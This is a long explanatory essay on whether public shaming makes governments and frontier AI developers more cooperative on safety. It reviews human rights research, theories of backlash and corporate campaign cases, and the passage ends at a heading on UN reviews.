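# Does public shaming make states and AI developers more or less cooperative on safety?

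## What is public shaming, and how would we know whether it worked?

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying an actor and condemning its conduct in order to change that conduct. Human rights groups shame governments, environmental campaigners shame oil companies, and tax authorities shame people who owe them money. The practice appeals most to critics who have no power to punish. No world police force can arrest a government for torturing prisoners, and much harmful corporate conduct is legal.

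In the 2020s critics also began publicly shaming governments and frontier AI developers over artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy that states which risks the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. When a company breaks a promise that no law backs, public criticism is one of the few ways outsiders can respond.

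An act of shaming has a critic, a target, an audience, an accusation and a demand. Researchers who count such acts in news reports record some of these parts directly. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes a dataset that logs each event as who did what to whom. In one entry, dated 1 November 2001, Human Rights Watch (the critic) demands action from the government of Macedonia (the target).

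That format leaves out the audience, which shaming needs to have any effect. The audience is everyone whose reaction can harm the target: voters, allies, customers, investors, staff, regulators. In *Regulatory Shaming*, a study of government agencies that shame companies, Yadin (2019) explains that the audience must hear the message, agree with it, and then act on it. A campaign aimed at a factory's employees fails if they see nothing wrong with what their employer does. So a campaign may have no effect because the target was stubborn or because the message never reached anyone who mattered, and these two failures call for different remedies.

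*Shaming in Corporate Law* points out that critics of a company can target the corporation, its individual managers or directors, or both. The accusation also has to be specific. Kinzelbach and Lehmann, in *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, say that a general statement on the importance of human rights is not shaming, while calling a particular person's detention arbitrary is. By that test, an open letter counts as shaming if it says that a named developer released a model without the tests it had promised, but not if it only warns that advanced AI is dangerous.

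Some definitions of shaming do not require a demand. The criminologist John Braithwaite's definition, on which Yadin builds, covers any expression of disapproval that has "the intention or effect" of producing remorse in the target or condemnation by others. A furious newspaper column would qualify even if its author demanded nothing. The narrower definition, which requires a demand, works better for questions about cooperation because without one the target has nothing to comply with.

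### Neighbouring kinds of pressure

Public shaming differs from private persuasion in having an audience, though the accusation and the demand can be word for word the same. Peer Steinbrück, the Social Democrats' candidate, drew this distinction before Germany's 2013 election when he argued that criticism of Russia's human rights record belonged "in bilateral talks rather than on the market square".

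Shaming differs from lawsuits and sanctions in what it takes from the target. Van Erp, in *Shaming and Compliance*, borrows a distinction from two legal scholars: prison takes liberty, a fine takes money, and shaming takes status. Unlike a critic, a court can also compel the target to act. In practice these measures overlap, because a lawsuit attracts publicity and a blacklist may carry penalties. Brazil's government has blacklisted districts with high deforestation since 2007, and van Erp notes that landowners in those districts also faced more paperwork for clearing licences and attracted more help from international NGOs. The shaming, the paperwork and the help could each have contributed to any drop in deforestation there.

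A shaming campaign deserves credit for what it achieves through third-party pressure, meaning penalties that others impose on the target because the criticism moved them to act. One example is a customer canceling a contract after reading about a company's safety record. The campaign doesn't deserve credit for the effects of an investigation that a regulator had already opened before anyone complained in public.

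Shaming is hardest to distinguish from neutral disclosure. In Yadin's example, a food label that lists grams of trans fat per serving leaves the judgement to shoppers. It would be shaming if the regulator instead ranked manufacturers from good to bad and added a condemning statement. But other people can add the condemnation later. Van Erp describes food inspectors who published hygiene scores to help customers choose, after which the media compiled lists of "filthy restaurants". Disclosure becomes shaming when someone publicly blames a named target, whoever first released the information.

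### What counts as success

"Cooperative on safety" can mean at least seven things, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | For a state | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Replying | Answers the accusation in public | Answers the accusation in public |
| Promising | Pledges a reform | Announces a voluntary commitment |
| Disclosing | Publishes records it had kept back | Publishes test results or incident reports |
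| Changing practice | Stops the conduct | Holds back a model until the tests are done |
| Accepting outside checks | Admits inspectors | Gives independent evaluators real access |
| Joining an agreement | Ratifies a treaty | Binds itself jointly with rivals |
| Keeping the agreement | Complies when doing so is costly | Complies when a rival might gain by it |

The order is only rough. Signing an empty treaty is easier for a government than reforming one prison, and a company that quietly fixes its testing has done more than one that signs a joint statement and doesn't act on it. Still, the list separates statements from actions, the distinction that campaigners and companies most often leave out when they announce a success.

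Human rights scholars distinguish commitment, such as ratifying a treaty, from compliance, which means changing behaviour. Rousseau (2018), in *Power, Mechanisms, and Denunciations*, reviews the "spiral model", a well-known account of how a government might move from commitment to compliance. In this model, campaigners first draw international attention to abuses. The government denies them and objects to outside interference. Under continued pressure it makes tactical concessions, then stops disputing the norm and ratifies treaties, and finally changes its behaviour. A government may not reach this last stage. Rousseau cites work showing that partial compliance can be fairly stable, because the government has done enough to relieve the pressure.

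Symbolic compliance is one way of settling early. The target offers a promise, policy or document that answers the criticism but doesn't change the criticised conduct. For example, a developer criticised for rushing its safety tests might publish a longer safety framework but ship its next model on the same schedule. Someone counting documents would record this as a success, even though the developer spent no more days on testing.

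Real campaigns do have mixed results like these. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton found that political rights often improved after shaming, but torture and killing did not decline. In *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, Schmidt (2025) found that United Nations reviews led states to prosecute more officials but set up fewer truth commissions. Any judgment of whether shaming "works" should therefore specify which outcome was measured and when. An angry denial in the first week might be the start of backlash, in which the target becomes less willing to do what critics ask, or it might be the second stage of the spiral, with concessions to follow.

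### The selection effect

Critics choose their targets selectively, and this distorts almost every simple comparison. Hafner-Burton reports that eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror in 2000, but only three of them were among the ten countries that Amnesty International criticised most intensely that year. The United Kingdom and the United States were also among those ten, despite having far better scores. Earlier research that she summarises found that Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on those whose abuses involved Western governments, for instance through military aid.

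Shaming can look more effective than it is when critics choose targets that have just had a bad year. Imagine ten firms with identical safety standards, each averaging 10 incidents a year over the long run. In one year, by chance, they record 15, 15, 12, 10, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6. Critics name the two firms that had 15, and the criticism has no effect. Each firm can still expect 10 incidents the next year, so the named firms fall on average from 15 to 10, and shaming appears to have cut their incidents by a third.

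The bad year in this example is realistic. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a firm with a true average of 10 a year will record 15 or more in about one year in twelve. In a group of ten such firms, at least two will do so in the same year about one year in five.

Comparing the named firms with the other eight increases the error. Those eight averaged 8.75 incidents in the first year because the group excludes the unlucky firms, and they too can expect 10 in the second. The named firms seem to improve by 5 incidents while the unnamed ones worsen by 1.25, so criticism that had no effect appears to have prevented 6.25 incidents per firm. The fair comparison is with firms that also had 15 incidents but were not named.

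Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is the reason medical trials include a placebo group. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* explains that people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so most would have improved anyway. The fall is smaller where firms really differ in safety. If *m* is the average count, *x* the named firm's count, and *r* the correlation between one year's counts and the next, the expected count next year is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). A count of 15 falls to 10 if *r* is zero, as in the example, and to 12.5 if *r* is 0.5.

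Selection can also make shaming look harmful. A state sliding towards civil war might have 20 political killings one year, 30 the next and 40 the year after. Critics shame it in the third year, and the following year there are 50. A calm neighbour, which nobody criticises, stays at 20. A researcher who compares the two will find that killings rose by 10 in the shamed state and not at all in the other. But the shamed state was already on course for 50 before the criticism. If the criticism had held the figure to 45, it would have saved five lives but still looked like a failure, because killings would have risen from 40.

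This second pattern seems likely to be common in human rights work, where, as Schmidt writes, publicity often reaches states "precisely because they are violating human rights". Critics may also choose targets based on how they expect them to respond. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues, in the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. If so, the average effect of these campaigns understates what criticism could do to a better-chosen target. A small campaign group, by contrast, needs victories and may pick the company it expects to give way. Its record will then be weak evidence of how shaming affects more resistant companies.

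Incident counts can be a misleading measure of whether shaming worked. A developer that starts reporting its incidents because of criticism will have more recorded incidents than before, even if its conduct has not changed.

### What each kind of study can show

A before-and-after case study follows one target through one campaign. Its strength is that it can show in detail who demanded what, when the target changed course, and what its managers or ministers said to one another. If a company reverses a decision within days and its chief executive cites the criticism as the reason, that is decent evidence that the shaming worked, though executives have their own motives for the reasons they give. But a single case cannot show what the target would have done if nobody had complained.

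Statistical studies can compare many targets at once. Hafner-Burton used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded whether Amnesty, two Western news magazines or the UN's human rights commission had criticised each country and looked at its conduct in later years, adjusting for earlier repression, wealth, population, democracy and war. Such adjustment accounts only for measured differences, so it misses anything critics could see that wasn't recorded in the data, such as a general preparing a crackdown. Hafner-Burton also tried to isolate the part of shaming unrelated to repression, using predictors such as the size of a country's armed forces, but these predictors were weak in the analysis of political terror, where she advised particular caution.

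In a natural experiment, a rule or accident determines who gets publicity for reasons unrelated to their conduct. From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, issued press releases about violators whose penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000. Firms fined slightly above the cutoff are much like firms fined slightly below it, except that only those above it get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to study how other workplaces reacted, because publicity may influence onlookers even if it doesn't influence the offender. Schmidt used a lottery held in September 2007, when the UN Human Rights Council drew lots to set the order of public reviews for most member states. States under review in a given year should therefore resemble those still waiting.

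These designs largely solve the selection problem, but they test a narrower question. OSHA's press releases came from an agency that could also inspect and fine, which most campaigners cannot do. Every UN member is eventually reviewed, so the lottery shows the effect of a review that all states undergo. A government might respond quite differently to being singled out while others escape criticism.

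Researchers can rarely randomise the shaming itself. Van Erp describes an experiment in three US states in which some tax debtors, but not others, received a letter warning that their neighbours would learn of the debt. Researchers can't do this to governments, so survey experiments randomise the audience instead. Some respondents read a criticism of their government or of a company, others don't, and the researcher compares their opinions. Random assignment removes selection bias, but the experiment measures only the opinions people report shortly afterwards. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether those opinions have consequences for the target and whether the target then changes its behaviour.

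Few research designs are available for studying how shaming affects frontier AI developers. There are only a handful of developers, most face continual criticism, and no lottery or cutoff determines which one gets bad headlines. Most of the direct evidence comes from before-and-after cases. Without a comparison group, researchers have to judge whether shaming caused a change by looking at its timing and the other pressures on the company at that moment.

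## Why might shaming produce compliance, and why might it produce defiance?

Theories of compliance identify who in the audience can pressure a criticized state or developer to change, and what those people can take away from it. According to theories of defiance, some of the same people may side with the target.

### Routes to compliance

The simplest reason a shamed target might comply is that it may otherwise lose something it needs from others. A company may lose customers, a governing party may lose votes, and a government may lose its allies' help. Rochelle Terman explains how this works between allies in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023). Countries depend on one another for trade, security and prestige, and Terman writes that such goods "can be withdrawn or withheld" from a country whose conduct others dislike (quoted in Conley Tyler's *The shamer's dilemma*, 2026).

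In one of Terman's examples, American criticism of Saudi Arabia put a valuable alliance at some risk after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. According to Aloisi's (2024) review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman suggests that the Saudi government responded by releasing some political dissidents, and that sustained pressure would have won larger reforms. The second claim is a guess, since the pressure wasn't sustained. Releasing a few prisoners was also a fairly easy concession for an absolute monarchy.

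People who object to a target's conduct often have no leverage over it. A government that jails its opponents, for example, has little to fear from their complaints. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) describes a way activists can get round this, which it calls the boomerang pattern. When their own government ignores or represses them, local activists send information to allies abroad, usually campaign groups. Those groups publicise the abuse and lobby their own governments or an international body, which then put pressure on the activists' government.

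Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, explains that activists use the boomerang when institutions are closed to them at home but open abroad. If institutions are closed in both places, activists have little chance of success. Access also depends on the issue. A democracy with an amnesty law may offer no way to seek trials for past abuses, and international human rights bodies are more open to campaigners than trade bodies are. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes how increasingly authoritarian governments have cut off foreign funding to the local groups that could start a boomerang, after which groups in Egypt, Russia, India and elsewhere closed or moved away.

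Even when foreign pressure arrives, it may do harm. *The path of the boomerang*, a statistical study of human rights campaigns, separated the campaigns' direct effect from their effect through sanctions and military interventions. The campaigns improved human rights overall, but the sanctions and interventions made conditions worse and offset part of the gain. This fits poorly with the boomerang model, in which third-party pressure produces the improvement. But sanctions and military interventions are the most severe kinds of pressure, and the result may not hold for milder ones, such as a cancelled state visit.

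Targets may also care about their standing among peers, even if they would lose nothing material. In the University of Chicago interview, Terman says that no country brags about abusing human rights, because governments want to belong to "the club of civilized nations". *Backlash against human rights shaming* (Snyder 2019) gives the example of foot-binding in China. Chinese nationalists argued that the custom made the whole country look backward to foreigners. These critics were insiders appealing to an ambition that many of their listeners already had.

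Businesses can put pressure on their peers too. If one manufacturer uses child labour, it may damage the industry's reputation and undercut competitors who pay adult wages, so those competitors have reason to want it to stop. This pressure depends on most peers behaving better than the target, so publicity that reveals widespread cheating could weaken it.

Pressure can also come from the target's own members. Foreign criticism may encourage citizens to organise against their government, and a company's staff may learn about its conduct from a news report. Snyder suggests that critics rarely reach powerful people directly, because politicians are used to abuse and executives have public relations advisers. Their families, colleagues and customers are easier to reach. But the insiders who feel the criticism most may have the least influence over policy. Research that Snyder cites found that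 boycotts of Israel were painful for cosmopolitan Israelis, while committed nationalists dismissed them.

### How shame turns to anger

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks that shaming by outsiders is more likely to provoke resistance than reform. His theory covers only emotionally charged criticism that attacks who the target is. It builds on psychologists' distinction between guilt, which concerns a bad action, and shame, which concerns a flaw in the person. Someone who feels guilty can apologise, repair the damage and move on, but someone who feels ashamed may see no way to put things right, and may give up or turn on the accuser.

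Snyder argues that whole groups can react this way because people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. In the experiments behind this idea, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, with no task and no reason to cooperate. The participants still favoured their own group when they shared out resources, even when this left their group with less in total. Snyder concedes that habit might explain the result equally well, because the participants had spent their lives learning to be loyal to groups.

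In Snyder's account, lasting resistance to shaming begins when an outsider condemns a practice that many people in a group accept. Those people take the criticism as contempt for themselves, and perhaps as a threat to their independence, and become angry. Religious or political leaders then offer them a story in which the critics are at fault. If those leaders build a mass movement or an institution around that story, the resistance can outlast the criticism.

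Critics may start this process by accident. Snyder read the ten most recent Human Rights Watch reports as of March 2019. All ten criticised senior policymakers, and the organisation's policy is to shame officials and individual violators, never whole nations or cultures. Yet in every case the government's conduct reflected common public attitudes, such as opposition to immigration or prejudice against a minority. People who held those attitudes could easily conclude that the report was about them.

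In Snyder's most concrete example, British churches in Kenya tried in the 1920s and 1930s to shame their parishioners into abandoning female genital cutting. Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, cited the campaign as an example of British cultural imperialism. By the end of the century, the rate of cutting had fallen to 35% in the Kabare region, where clergy discussed the practice with local people, but remained at around 60% in Kigare, where clergy used shaming and excommunication.

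The gap is in the direction Snyder's theory predicts, but nobody assigned the two approaches at random, and the regions had about seventy years to diverge for other reasons. Elizabeth Boyle, whose research supplies the figures, found that the intention not to cut was most strongly associated with mothers' having an income outside the home and with access to world media. Much of the remaining support for the theory comes from psychology, including transcripts of therapy sessions. This evidence is good support for the claim that shame can turn to anger, but we can't use it to estimate how often a shamed government or company will react that way.

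### Terman's three conditions

Terman also expects defiance, but puts more weight on the relationship between critic and target. She argues that shaming tends to backfire when the two have weak ties, when the critic lacks credibility, or when the criticism stigmatises the actor instead of the act.

Weak ties matter because they leave a critic with little to withdraw if the target refuses to comply. In 2010 European governments strongly condemned Iran over Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom a court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. Terman doubts that Iran's leaders cared much about this one prisoner, but thinks they could not give in to what they saw as Western bullying. Brazil, which was on better terms with Iran, then offered Ashtiani asylum, and Iran did not carry out the stoning. Terman considers Brazil's pressure much more effective than Europe's. That is plausible, but Brazil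 might not have spoken up if the European campaign had not made the case famous. In Terman and Erik Voeten's data on United Nations reviews, which cover many more cases, governments also accept criticism more readily from friends.

A critic loses credibility when it seems to have an ulterior motive or to be guilty of similar conduct. Iran answered American criticism by pointing out that the United States also executes prisoners. Keen (2025), in another review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recalls that Sri Lanka's government responded similarly in 2009, when Western governments criticised its assault on Tamil rebels and civilians while fighting their own "war on terror".

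Factual errors in a shaming campaign are just as damaging. In 2002, after a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning, foreign groups circulated petitions with errors about the case. Nigerians then accused local activists of colluding with foreigners, and the activists publicly asked the foreign groups to stop. In Keck and Sikkink's model, foreign allies strengthen local campaigners, but here the foreign groups weakened them.

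Stigmatising criticism is meant to lower the target's status. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman argues that rivals are especially likely to use it because they have no friendship to protect. A rival may not want the target to comply, since each new violation is another opportunity to condemn it. The target has little reason to believe that better conduct would end the criticism.

These conditions tend to occur together. A rival usually has weak ties to the target, an obvious motive for exaggerating and a harsh tone, so it is hard to tell from a few cases which of these causes the defiance. A rival could succeed by speaking more politely if tone matters most, but politeness would make little difference if ties matter most.

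Keen agrees with most of Terman's argument but warns against treating it as a reason for silence. During Sudan's famine in the late 1980s, foreign governments' reluctance to criticise was deeply damaging, and public exposure, when it finally came, helped end the famine. Afterwards, Sudan moved closer to the Middle East and Western governments lost influence in Sudan. The publicity may therefore have weakened the ties on which later criticism would depend.

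### What leaders gain by defying critics

Strong ties do not always lead a state to comply. When Uganda's parliament took up an anti-homosexuality bill in 2009, some versions of which included the death penalty, the harshest criticism came from Western allies, and some donors suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence from Western bullying, politicians competed to champion it, and parliament passed it, even though the pressure should have worked according to the theory of lost benefits.

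The political scientist Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that leaders win support at home by standing up to foreign pressure and lose legitimacy if they give in. President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda appears to have wanted a more moderate law than the Anti-Homosexuality Bill, but he signed it in front of the international media in 2014. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda said that President Obama's public threat was "the very reason" Museveni signed.

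The constitutional court later struck the law down because too few members of parliament had been present for the vote. In CISAC's interview *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman notes that many people believed Museveni controlled the court, and that the ruling let him drop the law "without appearing to cave in to foreign pressure". If that reading is right, foreign governments did have leverage over Museveni, but he could give in only once he had another reason to drop the law.

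Terman attributes the original defiance to Ugandans not sharing the norm. She says in the same interview that criticism works best when it comes from a strong ally and the target already accepts that the conduct is wrong. A government that agrees torture is wrong has to deny or excuse its use, while a government can boast about a criticized law if its voters see nothing wrong with it.

Some leaders may invite criticism. Terman suspects that Vladimir Putin promoted Russia's law against "gay propaganda" partly because Western outrage would increase his popularity. She adds that democracies may be more prone to defiance than dictatorships, because elected leaders depend more on the support of a public that the criticism has offended. However, research that Snyder summarises found that international performance rankings were more likely to improve conduct in democracies. Both claims can be true,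 because voters can punish a leader either for the abuse or for giving in to foreigners. Their choice probably depends on whether they agree with the criticism.

### When does a target give way?

One rule can combine the two sides. Let S be what continued criticism costs the target, C the cost of changing its conduct, and D what it gains by defying the critics. If the target gives way, it loses C. If it refuses, it loses S but gains D, so its net loss is S − D. Giving way is the better choice when C is smaller than S − D, or in other words when

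S > C + D.

Suppose a target loses 6 by giving way (C). If it refuses, it loses 8 from the shaming (S) but gains 1 from its supporters (D), a net loss of 7, so it gives way. The critics of a similar target use harsher language, which raises S to 9 but also angers the target's supporters, raising D to 4. That target still loses 6 by giving way but only 5 by refusing, so it refuses.

| | Milder criticism | Harsher criticism |
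|---|---|---|
| S, cost of continued criticism | 8 | 9 |
| C, cost of changing | 6 | 6 |
| D, gain from defiance | 1 | 4 |
| C + D | 7 | 10 |
| Result | Gives way | Refuses |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real target. The example shows how harsher criticism can hurt a target more and still make it less likely to comply. If C stays the same, extra harshness helps the critics only when it adds more to S than to D.

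All three quantities refer to costs and gains to the decision-maker. When donors suspend aid, the poor may lose medicine while the president gains votes. Keen points out that sanctions can benefit a government, because scarcity makes people more dependent on official favours and the government can blame foreigners for the hardship. Sanctions that look severe from outside may therefore add little to S and much to D, which is one possible reason they reduced the benefits of human rights campaigns.

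The rule also assumes that the criticism will stop once the target complies. Suppose in the milder case that the target expects half of the criticism to continue even if it complies. Changing its conduct would then spare it only 4 of the 8, which is less than the 7 it would give up, so it refuses. The criminologist Braithwaite recommends ending shaming with a ceremony that welcomes the offender back. In terms of the rule, such a ceremony makes it believable that compliance will end the criticism. Stigmatising criticism makes this less believable, because a target cannot easily correct a supposed flaw in its character.

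Many targets can avoid choosing between compliance and defiance. According to Aloisi, Terman describes a third response, deflection, in which governments play down or justify what they did. A target can also comply only symbolically. If the target in the milder case loses 1 by making a promise, and the promise reduces its loss from criticism from 8 to 3, it loses 4 in total, compared with 6 for real change and 7 for open refusal. A target would prefer the promise unless the audience could tell that its conduct had not changed.

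The rule is useful only if critics estimate the three quantities before they shame a target, for example by asking whether the target's supporters agree with the criticism and whether its leader could change course without losing face. After a refusal, anyone can explain it by saying that D must have been high.

### From states to companies

A company has no nation to rally, and few customers take criticism of it personally, so D is probably smaller for most companies than for most governments. Snyder's theory fits better where staff believe strongly in their employer's mission, because an attack on the company's character is then partly an attack on them. Nationalism can also play a part when the critic is a foreign regulator or campaign group, because politicians at home may defend the company as a national asset.

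Staff who agree with the critics can raise S instead. An employee can resign far more easily than a citizen can emigrate, and a frontier AI developer depends on specialists whom its rivals would gladly hire. Investors can also put pressure on a criticized company. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) explains that a campaign may alert shareholders to a problem they had overlooked, after which some sell their shares while others stay and press for change through proposals and votes against management. Investor pressure is weaker if the founders control most of the votes.

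Activists have used the boomerang against companies as well as states. *Boomerang politics* (den Hond and de Bakker, 2012) describes a campaign over a Honduran factory owned by Gildan, a Canadian clothing maker. The workers could not resolve their complaints with local managers, so they turned to a Honduran women's rights group, which worked with a network of campaigners in Canada. In January 2002 Canadian television reported 11-hour shifts, compulsory pregnancy tests and the dismissal of workers who tried to form a union.

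Gildan denied the allegations. It adopted an industry certification scheme, sought accreditation from an inspection firm and then endorsed a stricter labour standard. It later closed the factory and opened another, promising to favour the former workers in hiring. By the time the campaigners accepted a settlement, based on a weaker standard than they had wanted, the workers who first complained had lost their jobs. Den Hond and de Bakker observe that the certificates shifted the argument from the factory to the merits of rival certification schemes.

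Rivals affect companies more directly than they affect most governments, because a company that gives in to shaming can lose business to them. When Dutch campaigners urged the offshore oil supplier IHC Caland to give up a 1998 contract in military-ruled Burma, the company replied that another firm would take the work. It accepted a second contract in 1999. A new chief executive ruled out further contracts in Burma only in 2003, after campaigners had enlisted political parties and some of the company's financiers. The campaign may have worn the company down, or the change of leadership may have mattered more. An AI developer pressed to delay a model could make the same argument as IHC Caland, since its customers might move to a company that did not wait. Penalties for partial disclosure create a similar problem if they fall on developers that publish some of their test results but not on those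 that publish none.

Critics can try to make compliance less of a disadvantage by making the same demand of every company. A company loses less ground by raising wages if its competitors have to raise them too. The campaign against sweatshops began with Nike's suppliers in Indonesia, spread to its suppliers in other countries, and then took in Reebok and adidas. But shaming may also lose force when it targets every company, because each can say that its conduct is normal for the industry.

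Companies also differ in how vulnerable they are to shaming. In *The Corporate Boomerang*, McAteer and Pulver (2009) compared two campaigns over oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon, both with activist shareholders in a central role. The campaign against Burlington Resources was more successful than the one against Chevron, which they attribute to more united critics and a more vulnerable company. But Burlington's critics wanted it not to start drilling in two areas, while Chevron's wanted it to clean up damage from earlier operations. If the clean-up was the more expensive demand, a higher C could explain part of Chevron's resistance.

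## What do governments do after being shamed over human rights?

Most large statistical studies of shaming are about governments that abuse human rights, and the results conflict. Some researchers find that governments make visible concessions, such as holding elections or releasing prisoners, while torture continues. Others find less violence after criticism, especially when foreign governments join in. Some governments also appear to punish the people who complained about them.

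### Better elections, continuing torture

Hafner-Burton published the first global analysis in 2008. She gave each country a yearly terror score from 0 to 8, covering killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and a separate score from 0 to 6 for abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections. She looked at these scores in the year after criticism. Her measures of criticism included the number of press releases and reports Amnesty International issued about a country, and an index from 0 to 3 of how many of her three sources (Amnesty, the news magazines and the UN commission) had condemned the country that year.

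The only statistically significant link in her main results was that countries Amnesty criticised more had more terror the following year, but the difference was tiny. The printed coefficient on the logarithm of Amnesty's output is 0.015. Amnesty issued 19 documents on Iran in 2000, so Iran's predicted terror score is about 0.04 points out of 8 higher (0.015 × ln 19) than that of a similar country with one document.

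The results for particular abuses are more troubling. Each additional critic was associated with a torture score 0.047 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2. A country that all three critics condemned would score about 0.14 points worse than a similar country that none of them condemned. Disappearances also increased with the number of critics.

The evidence that political rights improved comes from her additional tests. In one, meant to isolate criticism unrelated to repression, each additional critic was associated with a fall of about 0.12 points in political rights abuses, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another, abuses were slightly lower three years after the criticism.

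Hafner-Burton offers two reasons why a government might improve some rights while terror continues. It may lack the capacity to stop the terror, because a president can sign an election law but cannot supervise every police cell. Or it may make an easy reform to please critics while using violence to ensure that the reform changes nothing.

She illustrates both with Nigeria. General Sani Abacha took power in 1993 and jailed critics, and in 1995 his government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners. Amnesty, Western magazines and the UN condemned him. Abacha held local elections and made small improvements to political rights law, while his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. He also issued a book and a video, *Not in Our Character*, that blamed foreign propaganda for Nigeria's reputation.

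Olusegun Obasanjo, who won the presidency after Abacha's death, had more interest in reform. He opened investigations into past abuses, dismissed senior military officers and began to restructure the police. Freedom House, whose ratings Hafner-Burton used for political rights, recorded a large improvement. But ethnic and local fighting killed almost 1,000 people within a few months of the transition, and Obasanjo could not disarm the groups responsible.

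The example also shows how easily yearly data can mislead. Abacha died of a heart attack, and the largest gains in political rights came under his successors. A dataset would record those gains as an improvement in a shamed country, although no campaign caused the death that made them possible.

### Do governments replace one abuse with another?

The strategic explanation implies that a reform can itself lead to more violence. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, call this counteraction and argue that earlier researchers had not demonstrated it. Counteraction requires shaming to improve one right and that improvement to make the government abuse another. Finding that political rights improved and torture increased after shaming does not show that the first caused the second, since elections might have improved in some countries and torture worsened in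 others.

Strezhnev and colleagues reanalysed Hafner-Burton's data, using only the years with data on both outcomes and filling in missing population figures. This gave them 2,173 yearly observations of countries, compared with her 1,828. They found no significant improvement in political rights after Amnesty's criticism, and so no clear evidence of the first step, a reform that governments could then counteract.

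The increase in terror was also no longer significant when they adjusted for terror in the three previous years, as she had, rather than just one. This suggests a selection effect, because adjusting for a single year misses abuses that had been building up for longer.

The reanalysis covers only Amnesty's criticism and does not retest the link between the three-critic index and torture. It therefore weakens the case that shaming increases terror but does not refute it.

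They also re-examined a finding by the political scientist Yonatan Lupu about a treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Countries that ratified it scored about 0.06 points better on freedom of association but 0.05 points worse on disappearances, both on scales from 0 to 2. If the whole effect on disappearances came through freedom of association, each point gained on association would cost 0.05/0.06, or about 0.8 points, on disappearances. But ratification might also affect disappearances directly. If that direct effect is *d*, the counteraction effect per point becomes

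(−0.05 − *d*) / 0.06.

If the treaty's direct effect on disappearances (*d*) is −0.05, it accounts for the whole estimated effect and counteraction is zero. Even if *d* is zero, the assumption most favourable to counteraction that many researchers would make, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Strezhnev and colleagues conclude that the evidence for counteraction would be convincing only if the treaty had an implausibly large direct effect on disappearances.

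Another reason for doubt is that researchers have used the same idea to explain opposite results, so neither result gives it much support. Hafner-Burton linked better political rights with more terror. Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt, whose work Strezhnev and colleagues also discuss, found that political rights got worse after the UN shamed countries for torture.

Darius Rejali, a historian of torture, has stronger evidence for a narrower kind of substitution. He argues that close monitoring led torturers, particularly in democracies, to adopt methods that are harder to detect. In those cases monitoring neither stopped the abuse nor created a new one.

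### When others join the criticism

Shaming may achieve more when others join the critic. Amanda Murdie and David Davis, who summarise their 2012 study for OpenGlobalRights, tested this using Reuters reports from 1992 to 2004 of shaming by more than 400 human rights organisations, covering about 130 states. The outcome they measured was physical integrity rights, which protect people from abuses such as torture and killing.

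Criticism from these organisations did not lead to improvement by itself, but it did when the target country had many rights organisations of its own, or when other governments, international bodies or prominent individuals abroad also criticised the government. This added pressure from abroad mattered more than local organisations, and with it improvement was likely even in countries that had no such organisations. The finding fits the boomerang model well and is encouraging for campaigners whom a government has shut out.

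It is less certain that the criticism caused the improvement than that the two occurred together. Foreign governments may join a campaign when they think a regime is about to give way, and local groups become more common where a government has already begun to relax its control. In either case, conditions would have improved more than elsewhere even without the extra criticism.

Two other studies support part of the mechanism by showing that criticism can lead third parties to impose economic costs. *Human rights NGO shaming and the exports of abusive states* (Peterson, Murdie and Asal, 2016) found that abuse alone was not enough to damage a country's exports. The damage grew as human rights organisations drew more attention to the abuse, and it depended on how far the importing countries respected human rights themselves. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*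 (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that the organisations' activities made sanctions against repressive governments more likely, mainly because of the information the organisations produced. Neither result shows whether the governments then changed their conduct.

The most hopeful findings concern mass killing. In *J'Accuse!* (2012), Matthew Krain studied ongoing genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) between 1976 and 2008. He found that the killing tended to become less severe after campaign groups, the media or international organisations condemned it. In *International Organizations and Government Killing* (2012), DeMeritt also found that shaming can save lives. The theory in that paper separates the government that wants the killing from the people who carry it out, so criticism could work either by changing the leaders' minds or by making their subordinates less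 willing to kill.

One reason shaming might work better against massacres than against torture is that a small group of leaders usually plans and orders a mass killing and can call it off. Torture often continues in police stations whatever the president wants. But leaders who order massacres tend to believe their own survival is at stake, which should make them care less about their reputation. Krain's result could also partly reflect regression to the mean, since critics are likely to be loudest when a massacre is at its worst.

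James Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) avoids some of the problems of yearly national scores by examining individual confrontations, which comes closer to observing government decisions. It covers 873 challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries from 1981 to 1995 and finds that governments repressed later challenges less after human rights criticism. But many Latin American countries were moving from dictatorship to elected government in those years, so the result may not apply to regimes under less pressure to liberalise.

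### Reviews at the United Nations

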